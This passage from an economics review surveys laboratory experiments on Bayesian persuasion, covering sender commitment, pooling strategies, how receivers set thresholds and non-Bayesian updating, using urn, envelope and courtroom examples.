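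In Nguyen's (2017) *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, the sender places two red cards and three blue ones in five envelopes, each red or blue. The computer picks one envelope. The receiver sees how the sender filled all five and the colour of the one picked, then guesses the colour of the card inside. The receiver earns one unit of experimental money for a correct guess, and the sender earns one if the receiver guesses red. The unit was worth 80 cents in a pilot and 25 cents in the main sessions. If the receiver guesses red when indifferent, the sender does best to put both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes.

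The table includes two extra versions of the urn experiment, one with no blank message and one with a higher threshold.

| Experiment | Prior | Threshold | Subjects | Share of blue sent as "red", best signal | Red guesses, best signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, six main versions | 1/3 | 1/2 | 384 | 1/2 with full commitment | 67% |
| Urn, two messages | 1/3 | 1/2 | 70 | 1/2 | 67% |
| Urn, higher threshold | 1/3 | 3/4 | 72 | 1/6 | 44% |
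| Envelopes | 2/5 | 1/2 | 144 | 2/3 | 80% |

### Does commitment matter?

In the six main versions of the urn experiment, the message follows the sliders with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent. Otherwise, the sender sees the ball and chooses again, as when a sender overrides an official report. In half of the versions he can send any message, and in the other half he can only name the true colour or send a blank.

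Fréchette and colleagues score each sender by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses of a hypothetical receiver who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. A useless signal scores 0, full disclosure scores 1 and the sender's best signal under full commitment scores 0.5.

| Chance that the sliders decide | Lies allowed: predicted | Lies allowed: observed | No lies: predicted | No lies: observed |
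|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment should make a sender more informative if he can lie, because receivers can then believe him, and less informative if he can't, because without commitment he ends up revealing everything. Both effects appeared but were smaller than predicted. Raising commitment from 20 to 100 per cent increased the score by 0.34 when lies were allowed and reduced it by 0.13 when they were not, against a predicted change of 0.50 in each case.

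At 20 per cent commitment, receivers' guesses barely depended on the slider settings. At 100 per cent, they guessed red more often when the settings made the message "red" stronger evidence of a red ball.

Under full commitment, the ban on lying should make no difference, since the sender can use the blank message in place of "red". But the scores were 0.77 with the ban and 0.34 without it, so the ban did matter for these subjects.

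### Do senders pool?

Many do, but a large minority don't. For the version with 80 per cent commitment and lies allowed, Fréchette and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort senders' choices into four groups:

- 46 per cent were close to the best strategy. Their average score was 0.51, almost exactly the prediction.
- 30 per cent sent "red" whatever the ball, both on the sliders and after seeing it.
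- 9 per cent were more truthful than the best strategy.
- 15 per cent fitted no pattern.

A typical sender stayed in the same group more than 80 per cent of the time, so these are mostly differences between people.

Fréchette and colleagues call the second group "commitment blind", because they set the sliders as if they had no power to commit. When lies are impossible, a commitment-blind sender reveals every red ball, because he would do so after seeing it. A third of choices in that version fitted this pattern. Commitment blindness therefore lowers the score when lies are allowed and raises it when they are not, which is the gap in the data. A dislike of lying can't explain the gap, because it would raise the score when lies are allowed. A model that combines the observed groups with random mistakes reproduces 70 to 80 per cent of the gap.

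These senders may behave this way because they misunderstand commitment, misjudge the receivers, or set the sliders to match what they would do after seeing the ball. Fréchette and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their experiment.

The mixture of types also makes averages misleading. Fréchette and colleagues' second measure of informativeness is the average posterior when the ball is red minus the average posterior when it is blue. At full commitment with lies allowed, it was 0.30, slightly above the predicted 0.25, although the first measure was well below its prediction. If 30 per cent of senders revealed everything and the rest revealed nothing, both measures would be 0.30 even though nobody was using the best signal.

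Senders choose better signals with practice and simpler tasks. In Nguyen's pilot, 60 subjects chose among six signals for 16 paid rounds, and the senders did no better than if they had chosen at random. She then cut the choice to four signals, told senders what each had earned on average, and ran 80 paid rounds with 84 new subjects. By the end, about 70 per cent of senders chose the signal she counts as optimal. In the urn experiment, removing the blank message raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.41, and the share of choices close to the most profitable rose from 44 to 63.5 per cent.

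Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (*Incentives or Persuasion?*, 2019) simplified the task further by building part of the best strategy into it. Their senders were close to that strategy on average, but the built-in part makes this weaker evidence that people would find the strategy themselves.

In a newer experiment, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) remove commitment. They let an informed sender pick which pieces of verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool, as a drug company might pick among its trials. They find that choosing favourable evidence often distorts communication more than showing too little of it. Some senders were "deception averse" and revealed more than predicted.

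### Do senders aim at the threshold or above it?

The signal Nguyen calls optimal is already above the threshold. If the sender puts both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes, a red envelope holds a red card half the time, and the receiver is indifferent. With only one blue card, the probability is 2/3. Four envelopes in five are red in the first case and three in five in the second, so the first is better for the sender only if an indifferent receiver guesses red at least three-quarters of the time. Nguyen assumes that the receiver doesn't. Most of Nguyen's experienced senders therefore left a margin, but it is hard to say how large a margin they wanted, because no probability between 1/2 and 2/3 is possible with whole cards.

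Sliders let senders choose any margin above the threshold. Fréchette and colleagues used the receivers' actual guesses to estimate what each signal would have earned. Full disclosure earned more than no information, and partial pooling earned more than either, as in the theory. But the most profitable signal was more informative than the one that would be best against a perfect Bayesian. Its score was 0.60, which means it sends "red" for about 37 per cent of blue balls instead of 50, and the probability of red after that message is about 0.57. When lies were impossible, the most profitable score was 0.75, equivalent to a probability of about 0.71.

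So senders did better by leaving a margin, as the analysis of wavering receivers suggests. But when lying was allowed, the average sender scored below 0.5.

The extra version with a threshold of 3/4 tests whether senders adjust to a more demanding receiver. The receiver earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red. The sender earned $3 for each red guess, which kept his expected payoff under the best signal at $1.33. The second measure of informativeness should have risen from 0.25 to 0.63, but Fréchette and colleagues found that it rose from 0.30 to 0.42. Many senders came close to the new best signal, but a smaller group kept to one that would have suited the old threshold and was not informative enough for the new one. The sliders were equally hard to use in both versions, so the complexity of the task can't explain the rise.

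### Do receivers accept when nearly indifferent?

Nguyen's receivers guessed as predicted in 91 per cent of rounds. Commenting on the experiment in *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion"*, Lu (2017) writes that more than 90 per cent of guesses were optimal. We can learn little about ties from these figures, because either guess is optimal when the colours are equally likely.

Receivers in the urn experiment were less reliable. In the version with two messages, they guessed red 57 per cent of the time when the posterior probability of red was above 1/2 and 11 per cent when it was below. Some guessed blue even when the ball was almost certain to be red. The wording of the message also affected their guesses. When red was at least as likely as blue, they guessed red 62 per cent of the time after the message "red" and 38 per cent after "blue".

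On average, acceptance rises gradually with the posterior and does not jump at 1/2. That could mean that every receiver guesses inconsistently, or that each has a firm threshold but the thresholds differ. Fréchette and colleagues tested this by estimating the threshold that best fits each receiver's guesses. In the version with two messages, 46 per cent of receivers followed a single threshold in all their guesses, and 89 per cent did so in more than 80 per cent of them. Only a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of a Bayesian's. Some of the others demanded too much evidence and some too little.

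A sender facing these people is much like one who doesn't know the receiver's reservation value. A pool at exactly 1/2 fails to persuade anyone who demands more.

### Why some receivers demand more than the threshold

The estimated thresholds count against noise as the main explanation, though it is the simplest one. Receivers who guessed at random near 1/2 would not stick to one cutoff so consistently. Fréchette and colleagues also tested for probability matching, in which people guess red with a probability equal to their posterior. A fixed threshold fits better for about 83 per cent of receivers in the main versions.

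Errors in updating are harder to separate from a real preference for stronger evidence, because both can lead to the same choice. A receiver who guesses blue after seeing sliders that imply a probability of 0.6 may have miscalculated the probability as 0.45, or calculated it correctly but wanted stronger evidence.

In a 2018 experiment on persuasion and reciprocity by Pak Hung Au and King King Li, senders chose the posteriors directly, so receivers had no updating to do, according to Fréchette and colleagues. If a receiver in such a design still refuses above the threshold, a calculation error can't be the reason. Au and Li's explanation is reciprocity, where people reward generous treatment and punish mean treatment even when doing so leaves them worse off. Under the basic rule, an indifferent receiver can punish the sender without losing anything. Fréchette and colleagues report that the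 experiment found departures from the standard theory.

Resentment at being left with no gain can't be the whole explanation, however. Aristidou and colleagues compared persuading people with paying them, which in theory should work in parallel ways. The people being influenced appeared to demand more when offered money, and principals (the experiment's senders) did better with persuasion. If only the lack of a gain mattered, the method should make no difference. Resentment also can't explain why some urn receivers guessed red on too little evidence, since they gave the sender more than they had to. Errors in updating can lead receivers to demand either too much evidence or too little.

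Fairness doesn't explain the behavior of the commitment-blind senders either. They earned almost nothing by sending "red" for every ball, while the receiver could expect $1.33 just by guessing blue. The most profitable signal would have given both sender and receiver more.

### What survives when people update wrongly

de Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that concavification still works for a large class of updating mistakes. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) calls these mistakes systematic distortions, meaning that the receiver's belief is a fixed function of the one that Bayes' rule would give. The sender can work out the correct posteriors, which still average to the prior, and plot his payoff against them. All that changes is where his payoff jumps.

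Suppose the judge in the courtroom example moves only 80 per cent of the way from the prior of 0.3 to the correct posterior. She then convicts when the correct posterior is at least 0.55, because her own belief is then at least 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5. If she moves 25 per cent too far, she convicts when the correct posterior is at least 0.46.

| Judge | Correct posterior she needs | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
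|---|---|---|---|
| Underreacts by 20% | 0.55 | 54.5 | 75.5 |
| Uses Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
| Overreacts by 25% | 0.46 | 65.2 | 64.8 |

The best investigation has the same form in all three cases, with one pool exactly at the judge's threshold. But she would be right 70 times with no investigation, so the evidence leaves a judge who overreacts worse off and one who underreacts better off.

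The result that the sender needs only one message per action is less secure. Suppose a defendant may be guilty of theft, guilty of fraud or innocent, and the judge overweights whatever is most likely by squaring each probability and rescaling. If a message makes innocence and one of the crimes equally likely, she puts guilt at 0.5 and convicts. But if the prosecutor merges the theft message and the fraud message, theft and fraud each have a probability of 0.25 and innocence has 0.5. The squares are 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.25, so she puts guilt at only 1/3 and acquits. The prosecutor therefore needs two separate messages to get convictions.

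This judge reaches different verdicts even though the correct probability of guilt is 0.5 each time. If a receiver makes similar mistakes about an offer, the posterior mean no longer determines what she does, so the sender can't use the curves and price functions that depend on it. These tools still work if her mistake depends only on the posterior mean.

In the urn experiment, the same posterior led receivers to guess differently after "red" than after "blue", so their behavior falls outside de Clippel and Zhang's class. A sender facing such receivers should take the wording of his messages into account.

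Mistakes may also change with the setting. In the model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024), people overreact when the environment is complex. An urn with two colours is a very simple environment, so receivers who judge offers with many possible values could err in a different direction. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose pooling the signals that AI systems give to human decision-makers into fewer categories, with cutoffs chosen to offset the users' biases.

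### Professionals, relationships and cutoffs

These experiments can't show how professional senders behave. A prosecutor or an advertiser has years of practice, advice from colleagues and much more at stake than the roughly $37 the average subject earned in the main urn sessions. Nguyen's results suggest that experience moves senders towards pooling, but her subjects got a table of average payoffs for four signals, which advertisers don't have.

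The experiments also can't show what happens when the same two people deal with each other repeatedly. Nguyen changed partners at random, as did Fréchette and colleagues, who said they did so to imitate a single meeting. A receiver therefore couldn't punish a sender who left her with nothing by refusing his next offer, and he had no reputation to protect. The software also held senders to the sliders they had set, so the experiments test how people use commitment, not whether anyone outside the laboratory has it.

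With only two colours, all blue balls are alike, so the sender also never has to choose which bad states to include. The urn and envelope experiments therefore don't test the cutoff at 0.4, which is the central prediction for the running example.

Field data could fill some of these gaps, but *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* describes the non-experimental evidence as sparse. An experimenter knows what the sender wants because she sets his payoff. Outside the laboratory, a researcher who sees an odd disclosure rule can't easily tell whether the sender made a mistake or had a different goal. With the paper's test, the researcher doesn't have to assume what the sender wants, but does have to know the receiver's preferences.
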